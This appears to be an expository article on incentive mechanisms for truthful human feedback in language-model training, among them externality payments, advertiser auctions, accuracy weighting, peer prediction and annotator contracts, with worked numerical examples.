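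Neither shortcut addresses the fact that the real model isn't the best possible policy. Suppose honest reports lead to a policy worth 8 in total, but training missed one worth 10. A group that can steer training to the better policy by misreporting gains 2. If everyone else is honest, that lie benefits the groups as a whole. But the company can no longer promise that honesty is the best strategy, and groups that try to outguess the training may well make the outcome worse.

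### Choosing among sampled replies

In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), Soumalias, Curry and Seuken avoid this problem by not fine-tuning. They study advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies. Each new question may interest a different set of advertisers, so training a model for each set would be impractical anyway.

Suppose a user asks for help planning a weekend in Lisbon, and an airline and a hotel chain would each like a mention. The platform has a language model write ten candidate replies, and each advertiser reports a value for each one. The platform then picks a reply at random, with higher odds for replies that have a higher total reported value and for replies that its ordinary model would be more likely to write. Taking the ordinary model into account protects the user, who wanted travel advice.

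With only ten candidates, the platform can calculate the best probabilities exactly, as in the example with X and Y. It can also repeat the calculation without the airline, so it doesn't need a second model to set the airline's payment. Honesty is the advertisers' best strategy however few candidates there are, because the values they report don't affect which replies are on the list. The drawback of a short list is that it may leave out a good reply, which makes the result worse.

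Soumalias and colleagues prove that as the number of candidates grows, the replies approach those of a model fine-tuned optimally for these advertisers. Their auction, MOSAIC, also ties each advertiser's net gain to its contribution to social welfare, and almost guarantees that no advertiser loses by taking part. In experiments on synthetic queries, it produced high value for advertisers and high revenue for the platform with little computation.

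The approach suits organisations that will pay for influence one reply at a time. It wouldn't help a developer who wants annotators' views to shape a model that then runs without their input, because it needs the advertisers' values each time the model answers.

### Charging annotators for each question

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, set the charge separately for each question, before any training. Each annotator gives every answer a probability, such as 60% for the first and 40% for the second, to show how much she likes it, rather than picking a winner. The developer combines these reports into one set of probabilities and trains the model on answers drawn from it.

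Park and colleagues consider a family of ways to combine the reports. One takes the ordinary average. Another, at the extreme, takes the lowest probability that anyone gave to each answer and rescales the results to add up to one. They use this extreme rule to show why annotators might lie. One annotator reports her true view, (0.6, 0.4), and all the others report (0.2, 0.8). The lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, so the result is (1/3, 2/3). If she instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 2/15, and the result is exactly her own view, (0.6, 0.4), however many other annotators there are.

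Their model assumes that an annotator wants the combined probabilities to be as close as possible to her own. With d as the measure of distance, the developer picks the probabilities with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Annotator i's charge is

the others' total distance from the result − the smallest total distance they could have had

This is the externality payment again, with distance in place of lost value. Park and colleagues prove that it makes honest reporting the best strategy. They also prove that each rule in their family minimises the total for some choice of d, so a developer can choose the rule first and then work out the matching charge.

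If four annotators report (0.2, 0.8) and a fifth honestly reports (0.6, 0.4), the ordinary average gives the first answer a probability of 0.28. Under the KL divergence, the suitable distance for this average, her distance from the result is 0.22, and her charge is 0.07. If she reports (1, 0) instead, the average rises to 0.36. Her distance falls to 0.12 but her charge rises to 0.24, so her total cost, distance plus charge, rises from 0.29 to 0.36.

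A developer can compute these charges without training any extra models, because they depend only on the reports. But the theorem makes a strong assumption about what annotators want. Someone who reports (0.6, 0.4) because she isn't sure which answer is better doesn't necessarily want the model to give the second one 40% of the time. If she would rather it always gave the first, her goal differs from the one the theorem assumes, and the charge may not make honest reporting her best choice. The theorem also treats the combined probabilities as the outcome, although a trained model may depart from them and will answer many questions that nobody rated.

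Park and colleagues didn't test the charge. Their experiments cover other parts of the paper, such as fitting separate reward models to five annotators of text summaries.

### Payments from pairwise labels

All three methods need more from participants than a choice between two responses. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute VCG payments from pairwise choices alone. The paper applies this to electricity use, where a grid operator asks households to move their heating or laundry to other times. A household may not be able to put a price on the inconvenience, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers.

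The operator asks each household K questions and fits a Bradley–Terry model to its answers. It then chooses the schedules with the lowest estimated total cost and pays each household according to the VCG formula. The operator pays the households, rather than charging them, because they are providing it with a service.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a household gains at most order d√(log(1/δ)/K) by lying, where d is the number of features. As with the median method, quadrupling the number of answers halves this bound. Landolt and colleagues need no separate condition on coverage, because the operator chooses the questions to be as informative as possible. They also allow any kind of lie, including changing strategy halfway through and flipping individual answers, which Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude. The result requires more than d(d + 1)/2 questions per household, which is 120 for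 the 15 features that Wojtowicz and colleagues used for language model responses.

The scale would be the hardest part to carry over to language models. Landolt and colleagues assume that a household's answers become more consistent as the difference in cost grows, at a known rate that is the same for everyone. A household that chooses one schedule 73% of the time is then taken to save one unit of money by it, and one that chooses it 95% of the time is taken to save about three. But some people are more decisive than others. An annotator who always labels carefully would appear to care a great deal, and the developer would set everyone's charges, including hers, accordingly.

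A developer could check the scale by attaching money to the choices, for example by asking whether an annotator would rather have response *a*, or response *b* and five dollars. In Landolt and colleagues' formula, the payment affects the choice in the same way as the cost, so varying it would show how decisive each annotator is, though it would also make labelling more like a sales negotiation.

### Charging people who expect a wage

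Annotators are normally paid for their work, and few would agree to pay to do it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing RLHF systems impose no such charge. They suggest that a government agency could levy it as a tax, or that a technology company could use personalised negative payments.

A simpler answer is for the developer to pay everyone a flat fee and deduct the charge from it. The fee gives annotators no more reason to lie than before, because it doesn't depend on their own reports. In the opening example, a fee of 5 would leave group 1 with 1 and the other groups with 5 each.

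The money can't go to the groups that lost out, though. If the developer passed group 1's payment on to groups 2 and 3, group 2 could gain by claiming that Y is worth 3.9 to it instead of 3. X would still win, by 5 to 4.9, but group 1's payment would rise from 4 to 4.9, and group 2 would share in the increase.

Deductions would do harm if applied to contractors who have no stake in the model. The payment rewards a participant for reporting what the model's behaviour is worth to *her*. A contractor who doesn't care how the model behaves therefore does best to report that she is indifferent, which changes nothing and so incurs no deduction. The developer hired her to judge which response better meets the guidelines, and would no longer get that judgment. Externality payments make more sense for users, outside organisations or a panel with authority over the model's behaviour.

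### Money as the measure of what matters

The proofs assume that every participant's utility is her value from the model minus her payment, in the same units. Sun and colleagues also scale values so that each group's best response is worth exactly 1 per member, which implies that members of every group have the same amount at stake. If one group's members actually care three times as much, that group has the same incentives as one three times as large, so it will claim to be three times its size and pay the higher bill. This may be better for total welfare, but the company can no longer treat the reported sizes as headcounts.

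Even if everyone reports honestly, "value" here means willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. In the earlier example of ten students and an admissions chatbot, nine would each lose one unit if the chatbot mentioned Pell Grants, and the tenth would gain 30. The tenth student would have to pay 9 for the mention. If she can afford only 5, the chatbot leaves out the grants, although mentioning them would do far more good than harm. The mechanism would fail in the very case where counting strength of feeling was supposed to help, because the students who need the grants have the least money.

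This may not matter much if the groups are hospitals or departments with similar budgets, but it is probably the most serious objection if the model serves the public. A developer can't remove it by adjusting the formula.

### Groups that lie together

The guarantee covers one group lying at a time, so groups can still gain by lying together. In the opening example, suppose groups 2 and 3 each claim that Y is worth 6 to them. Y wins by 12 to 5. It would still have won by 6 to 5 if either group had been left out, so neither group changed the outcome alone and neither pays anything. They get a response worth 4 to them in total, group 1 loses one worth 5 to it, and the developer collects nothing.

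Group 2 can do this without an ally by registering twice and claiming 6 under each name. The median method is also vulnerable to duplicate accounts, but there a cheat needs enough of them to shift the median. Here two accounts are enough, however many honest participants there are, provided that each claims more than everyone on the other side combined. A cap on claims would limit this, but it would also limit people who honestly care that much. Checking identities would be a better defence, though it is easier with a handful of hospitals than with thousands of anonymous users.

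Small payments to many people are also expensive to process. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* gives this as a reason to avoid using money when the annotators are phone users who answer one query at a time. It instead changes how much weight each person's later answers receive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places VCG-style charges alongside strategyproof training and peer prediction, an older approach that pays people according to how their answers relate to others'.

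## Scoring annotators by accuracy or by agreement with others

Under externality payments, annotators pay for changing the model, which few would accept. A developer can instead score their labels and give high scorers more influence or more money. But the labels have to be scored against something, and there is no answer key for questions like whether a town should close its centre to cars. The developer can wait to see which responses customers prefer, or use peer prediction, which compares each annotator's labels with those of other annotators.

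### Weighting annotators by past accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use customers' reactions. They model labelling as a game with many rounds, perhaps one a week. Each round has three stages:

1. The current model writes pairs of responses. For each pair, every annotator reports a probability that the first response is the better one.
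2. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the next policy on it by direct preference optimisation.
3. Customers use the new model, and the developer learns which response in each pair they prefer. It then multiplies each annotator's weight by 1 − α × (her average squared error), where α is a small positive number.

Every annotator starts with a weight of 1. An annotator's error is the difference between their report and the outcome, which is 1 if customers prefer the first response and 0 if they prefer the second.

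Honesty is the best strategy because of the squaring. If an annotator believes the probability is p and reports r, she expects a squared error of

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she reports p. When p = 0.7, her expected error is 0.21 if she honestly reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she exaggerates and reports 1. A larger error lowers her weight in every later round.

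The proof assumes that she wants to maximise her total weight over all rounds, but her influence depends on her *share* of the weight. Suppose two annotators have equal weights, one reports 1, and the other thinks both outcomes are equally likely. The second maximises her expected share by reporting slightly more than 0.5, although the gain is tiny when α is small.

An annotator who cares about the model itself has a much stronger reason to lie. With five annotators and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12. If each round has 50 prompts and she reports 0 instead of 0.7 on one of them, she expects to lose only about 0.1% of her weight. If all five annotators have equal weights, her lie moves the average on that prompt by 14 percentage points. In the last round, she loses nothing by lying, because her weight won't be used again.

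Hao and Duan also prove that taking the median report isn't truthful in their game. This doesn't contradict Moulin's result, which covers voters who want the median to be close to their own views. Hao and Duan's annotators want the developer to pick their own report as the median, so they may all report the same number, whatever they believe.

To measure how well the developer does, Hao and Duan use *regret*, which is the total squared error of the weighted averages minus that of the most accurate single annotator. With equal weights or medians, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Under their rule, with T rounds and N annotators, it is at most

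3 × √(T ln N / 2)

so the average regret per round falls towards zero, but slowly. With five annotators and 100 rounds, the bound is 0.27 per round. A developer who ignored the annotators and always predicted 0.5 would have a squared error of only 0.25. Bringing the bound down to 0.05 takes about 2,900 rounds, or 56 years of weekly ones.

The bound is a worst case, and the rule did better than equal weights or medians in simulations based on summaries of Reddit posts. With five annotators, it gave more weight to the more accurate ones. With 100, its average regret fell towards zero as the number of rounds grew, while regret under the other two methods did not. But Hao and Duan generated both the annotators' preferences and the customers' verdicts at random, so the simulations don't show whether a developer could observe such verdicts. Observing them would require customers to judge both responses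 in a pair. Low regret also helps little if even the best annotator is inaccurate.

### Why paying for agreement invites identical labels

Peer prediction doesn't need customers' verdicts. Its simplest form, called output agreement, pays an annotator whenever her label matches a colleague's.

Suppose annotators compare a cautious response with a detailed one on many prompts. When two of them label honestly, both pick the cautious response on 68% of prompts and both pick the detailed one on 8%. They disagree on the other 24%, half in each direction. Each annotator therefore picks the cautious response 80% of the time. The developer pays $1 for each match:

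| Behaviour | Pay for agreement on the same prompt | Agreement between labels on different prompts | Pay after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | $0.76 | $0.68 | $0.08 |
| One annotator always picks "cautious", the others are honest | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0 |
| Everyone always picks "cautious" | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| One annotator tosses a coin, the others are honest | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |

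When an annotator prefers the detailed response, a colleague agrees with her only 40% of the time. If she is paid for agreement, she earns more by picking the cautious response, and her incentive to do so grows as others do the same.

The same thing can happen when no label starts with a clear majority. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) consider people who see fine differences in quality but can report only "high" or "low". Let average quality be 0, and suppose everyone is told to say "high" above 0.1. Someone who judges an item to be 0.11 expects a colleague to say "high" only 48% of the time, so she says "low". The cutoff rises to 0.13, then 0.16, until everyone says "low" about everything. A cutoff of exactly 0 would hold in theory, but any small deviation from it would start the same drift.

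Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013. The developer takes the rate at which an annotator's labels match a colleague's on the same prompt and subtracts the rate at which they match on unrelated prompts. Someone who always gives the same label matches equally often either way, so she earns nothing. An honest annotator still earns 8 cents because her label contains information about the prompt. The developer can multiply the payment if 8 cents is too little.

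This doesn't fully solve the problem of fine differences. Frongillo and colleagues show that the subtraction can make a useful cutoff stable, but there is often only one such cutoff, and the developer can't choose where it lies. They suggest asking for "low", "medium" or "high" and converting the answers to two categories afterwards, which gives the developer more choice.

### Three linked comparisons

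Dasgupta and Ghosh's method assumes that all tasks are alike before anyone looks at them and that their answers are independent. Comparisons among the same few responses aren't independent, because if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, then *x* is probably better than *z*. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this dependence to set the payment.

Suppose an annotator compares *x* with *y*. The developer finds a third response, *z*, one colleague who compared *z* with *y*, and another who compared *z* with *x*. If the annotator picks *x*, she receives

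- 2 if the colleagues picked *z* over *y* and *x* over *z*, which fits her label;
- −2 if they picked *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, which contradicts it;
- 0 otherwise.

If she picks *y*, the signs reverse. Suppose she prefers *x* and therefore expects a colleague to pick *z* over *y* 60% of the time, but *z* over *x* only 40% of the time. Her expected payment is then 0.4 if she labels honestly and −0.4 if she lies. If everybody labels without reading the responses, the average payment is zero. A developer can add 2 to every payment so that nobody owes money.

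The proof relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if annotators pick *x* over *y* more than half the time, and *y* over *z* more than half the time, they must pick *x* over *z* more often than they make either of those choices. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition. The proof also assumes that annotators start with the same beliefs, expect no response to be better than another before reading them, and differ only through random noise.

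Chen, Feng and Yu then prove that honesty is each annotator's best strategy if the others are honest, which makes it a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*. This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, which requires honesty to be the best strategy whatever the others do. No equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more than honesty. Annotators would earn the same if they all reversed every label, but they have no obvious reason to coordinate on that.

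Each annotator needs to label only one pair, but the developer must also collect the two linking comparisons. In the worst case this multiplies the number of pairs by six.

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of people earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half when everyone answered at random. A person who switched to random answers while the others kept their real ones also tended to earn less. The main test used 249 women of similar age, most of whom had grown up in the same parts of Japan. The researchers chose this group to avoid large violations of transitivity, so the result is weaker evidence about annotators with varied tastes. They report that the payment also worked in less uniform groups.

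### When the bonus has a cutoff

These payments make honesty best *on average*, but an annotator whose reward depends on passing a cutoff may still do better by labelling dishonestly. Suppose the developer uses the subtraction method on two prompts and dismisses anyone with the lowest possible score. With the percentages in the earlier example, an honest annotator gets that score 2.9% of the time. An annotator who always picks the cautious response has a lower average score but never gets the lowest one, so she is never dismissed.

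Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, define a stronger condition to rule this out. A payment is *stochastically dominant truthful* if, when the other annotators are honest, honesty gives an annotator at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy does. She then has no reason to lie under any reward that rises with her score.

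A developer can always achieve this by turning the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize. But the prize is then weak evidence of the quality of the annotator's work. When the score is simple agreement over 100 questions, it becomes ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation.

Zhang and colleagues propose *enforced agreement* instead. The developer decides in advance how many of each label to count, for instance 80 "cautious" and 20 "detailed". If an annotator gives more than 80 "cautious" labels, the developer reverses randomly chosen ones until the numbers fit, then pays her for simple agreement. In the earlier example, honest labels that fit the quota produce an average of 76 matches in 100. If she gives 100 "cautious" labels, the developer reverses 20 of them and the average falls to 68. The developer can still train on the original labels.

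With two possible labels, this scoring method is stochastically dominant truthful whenever one annotator seeing a label makes a colleague more likely to see it too. The example meets this condition, because a colleague picks the detailed response 40% of the time when the annotator prefers it and 15% of the time when she doesn't. The guarantee requires independent questions, so it suits pairs from unrelated prompts better than linked comparisons among the same responses.

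Zhang and colleagues estimated the cost by simulating 50 workers on 500 tasks, using agreement rates from a dataset of judgments about chemical compounds. They paid a bonus to workers who scored above the 75th percentile. Enforced agreement needed the smallest budget for a given level of effort, and its advantage over payments proportional to the score grew when the developer wanted more effort.

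### Agreement between whole rankings

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) return to simple agreement but apply it to rankings. An annotator gains a point for each pair that she and another annotator put in the same order and loses a point for each pair they put in opposite orders. The total is a version of Kendall's τ.

Scoring by simple agreement failed in the earlier example because everyone knew that "cautious" was the common label. If annotators don't expect any response to be better than another before reading them, they have no common ranking to copy. An annotator's own judgment that *x* is better than *y* is then her best evidence about what her colleagues will say.

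The formal assumption is called *stochastic order consistency*. Each response has a true quality, and an annotator is more likely to perceive two responses in the right order than in the wrong order. Annotators can differ in accuracy, but the true order is the same for all of them. Under this assumption, honest ranking is stochastically dominant truthful. The method also works when each annotator ranks only some of the responses, as long as other annotators rank the same pairs.

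In simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest rankings earned more than random ones across the whole range of payments, as the theorem predicts. On the sushi data, honest rankings usually earned more, but the dominance didn't hold everywhere. The average payment fell steadily as the researchers scrambled one person's ranking. In the synthetic tests, as the number of items grew, the score was also more sensitive to an annotator's accuracy than any of the six alternatives.

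Annotators can still collude by all submitting the same ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each person, so that a rule like "put the first one on top" no longer gives everyone the same ranking. But annotators could agree to rank responses by length, which shuffling doesn't hide, and they would then match on every pair without judging quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem of such "cheap signals". The payment for three linked comparisons is also vulnerable. If everyone picks the longer response, the average payment is 2/3, more than the 0.4 that the honest annotator expected.

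### Contracts and monitoring

A developer can also check annotators directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an annotator either reads a pair carefully or picks a response at random. Careful reading takes effort, and the developer can't observe how often she chooses to do it. It can only inspect some of her labels and link her pay to the results.

The usual way to check an annotator is to compare her labels with an expert's. This works badly for preferences, because a careful annotator may sincerely disagree with the expert. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether she agrees with herself when she labels the same pair again. They show that this can require inspecting fewer labels than comparison with experts.

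They then compare a binary contract, which pays the annotator a bonus if she passes the inspection, with a linear contract, which pays in proportion to her average result. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe her effort, but the shortfall shrinks as the company inspects more labels. With n inspected labels, it is of order 1/√(n log n) for the binary contract and 1/n for the linear one. Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts these rates by 56% for the binary contract and 75% for the linear one. No other contract can improve on the 1/n rate, though with few inspections the unknown constants may matter more than the rates.

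That ranking depends on the annotator being able to choose any level of care. Earlier work found that binary contracts are optimal when she can choose only among a few fixed levels.

Developers can also improve the gold-label check by choosing pairs on which the preference is highly certain, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes. This reduces the risk of penalising sincere disagreement. The paper also cites evidence that colluding annotators can defeat gold questions.

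Liu and colleagues designed their contracts to prevent tiredness and shirking, not strategic labelling, and they explicitly don't assume that annotators have bad intentions. Paying for consistency could also shift the overall results, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that average harm ratings changed when they removed highly inconsistent annotators.

### When a bonus can deter a strategic annotator

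Chen, Feng and Yu state that their annotators care only about pay and exclude anyone who wants to distort the ranking. Stochastic dominance doesn't cover her either, because it considers only how much an annotator values her score, not how much she values the resulting model. An annotator with views about the model will be honest only if

expected bonus lost by lying > expected gain from the changed model

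The earlier example of burying a rival shows how large the bonus may have to be. Three annotators ranked four responses A, B, C, D and two ranked them B, A, C, D. One of B's supporters could make B win by moving A to last place. Suppose the developer pays for agreement between rankings, as Chen and colleagues propose, and she knows what the others will report:

| Her report | Her agreement score | Top-ranked response |
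|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D (honest) | 18 | A |
| B, C, D, A (burying A) | 2 | B |
| A, B, C, D (copying the majority) | 22 | A |

Burying A loses her 16 points, or 16 cents if each point is worth one cent. That is enough to deter her if she cares only slightly whether the model writes A or B.

Now suppose that having the model write B is worth $200 to her. The developer would have to pay more than $12.50 a point. If all five annotators are honest, their scores add up to 96 points, so labelling this one prompt would cost at least $1,200. The developer doesn't know which prompts matter to her, and paying this much on all 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training set would cost about $40 million. Deducting a fixed sum from everyone's pay would reduce the bill, but then an annotator with a low score might owe the developer money.

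With an agreement bonus, the developer has to guess in advance how much the most motivated annotator stands to gain. An externality payment avoids this problem because the charge rises with the harm a report does to others.

Annotators lose less by lying if they coordinate. If both of B's supporters bury A in the same way, they still agree with each other on every pair, so each loses 12 points instead of 16. In a larger group of allies, each member would lose even less, because more colleagues would be telling the same lie.

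### Whether agreement pay punishes honest minorities

The annotator in that example earns the most, 22 points, by copying the majority. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes she learns about her colleagues' views only from her own judgment of the responses. If she already knows most of them prefer A, she has a reason to hide her preference for B.

The effect is larger when annotators are polarised. Suppose 80% of them rank three responses *x*, *y*, *z* and the other 20% rank them *z*, *y*, *x*. Under the payment for linked comparisons, an annotator in the minority expects to earn −1.2 if she honestly picks *z* over *x*, and 1.2 if she picks *x* over *z*. If the developer adds 2 to every payment, these become 0.8 and 3.2, so she earns a quarter as much by being honest as by conforming. If she doesn't realise she is in a minority, she may stay honest, but she will earn less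 than her colleagues for equally careful work.

Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge that their assumption may fail for political opinions and other polarised questions. Their example is an early adopter of new phones whose pay depends on two late adopters with opposite priorities. They consider the assumption reasonable where people broadly agree on quality, which they expect for many language model outputs.

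Hao and Duan's weighting can remove a minority's influence. Suppose 80% of customers prefer the first response in every pair. One annotator shares their taste and always reports 1, while another has the opposite taste and always reports 0. With α = 0.12, the second annotator's weight after 100 rounds is about 1/2,000 of the first's. She could keep a high weight by reporting 0.8, her best prediction of what customers will say, but then the developer wouldn't learn her preference.

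*Carrot and Stick* includes another payment that may treat minorities better. It rewards a person for agreeing with a friend and penalises her for agreeing with someone who isn't a friend, on the theory that friends tend to think alike. Chen, Feng and Yu tested it on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, 32% of whom listened to Lady Gaga. More than 76% of users earned a positive amount by answering honestly, and the average payment was 0.37, compared with almost zero for random answers. The developer would need to know who is friends with whom, and someone who disagrees with her friends would still lose money.

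*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls the assumption of shared prior beliefs the biggest barrier to using the method. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can restore the incentive to be honest when their prior beliefs differ. But enlarging the pool would not solve the problem in the polarised example, where members of the minority would still be outnumbered four to one.

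The self-consistency check proposed by Liu and colleagues doesn't penalise an annotator for disagreeing with others, so it suits questions on which people legitimately differ. But on those questions it can't distinguish a sincere minority view from a lie that an annotator repeats every time.
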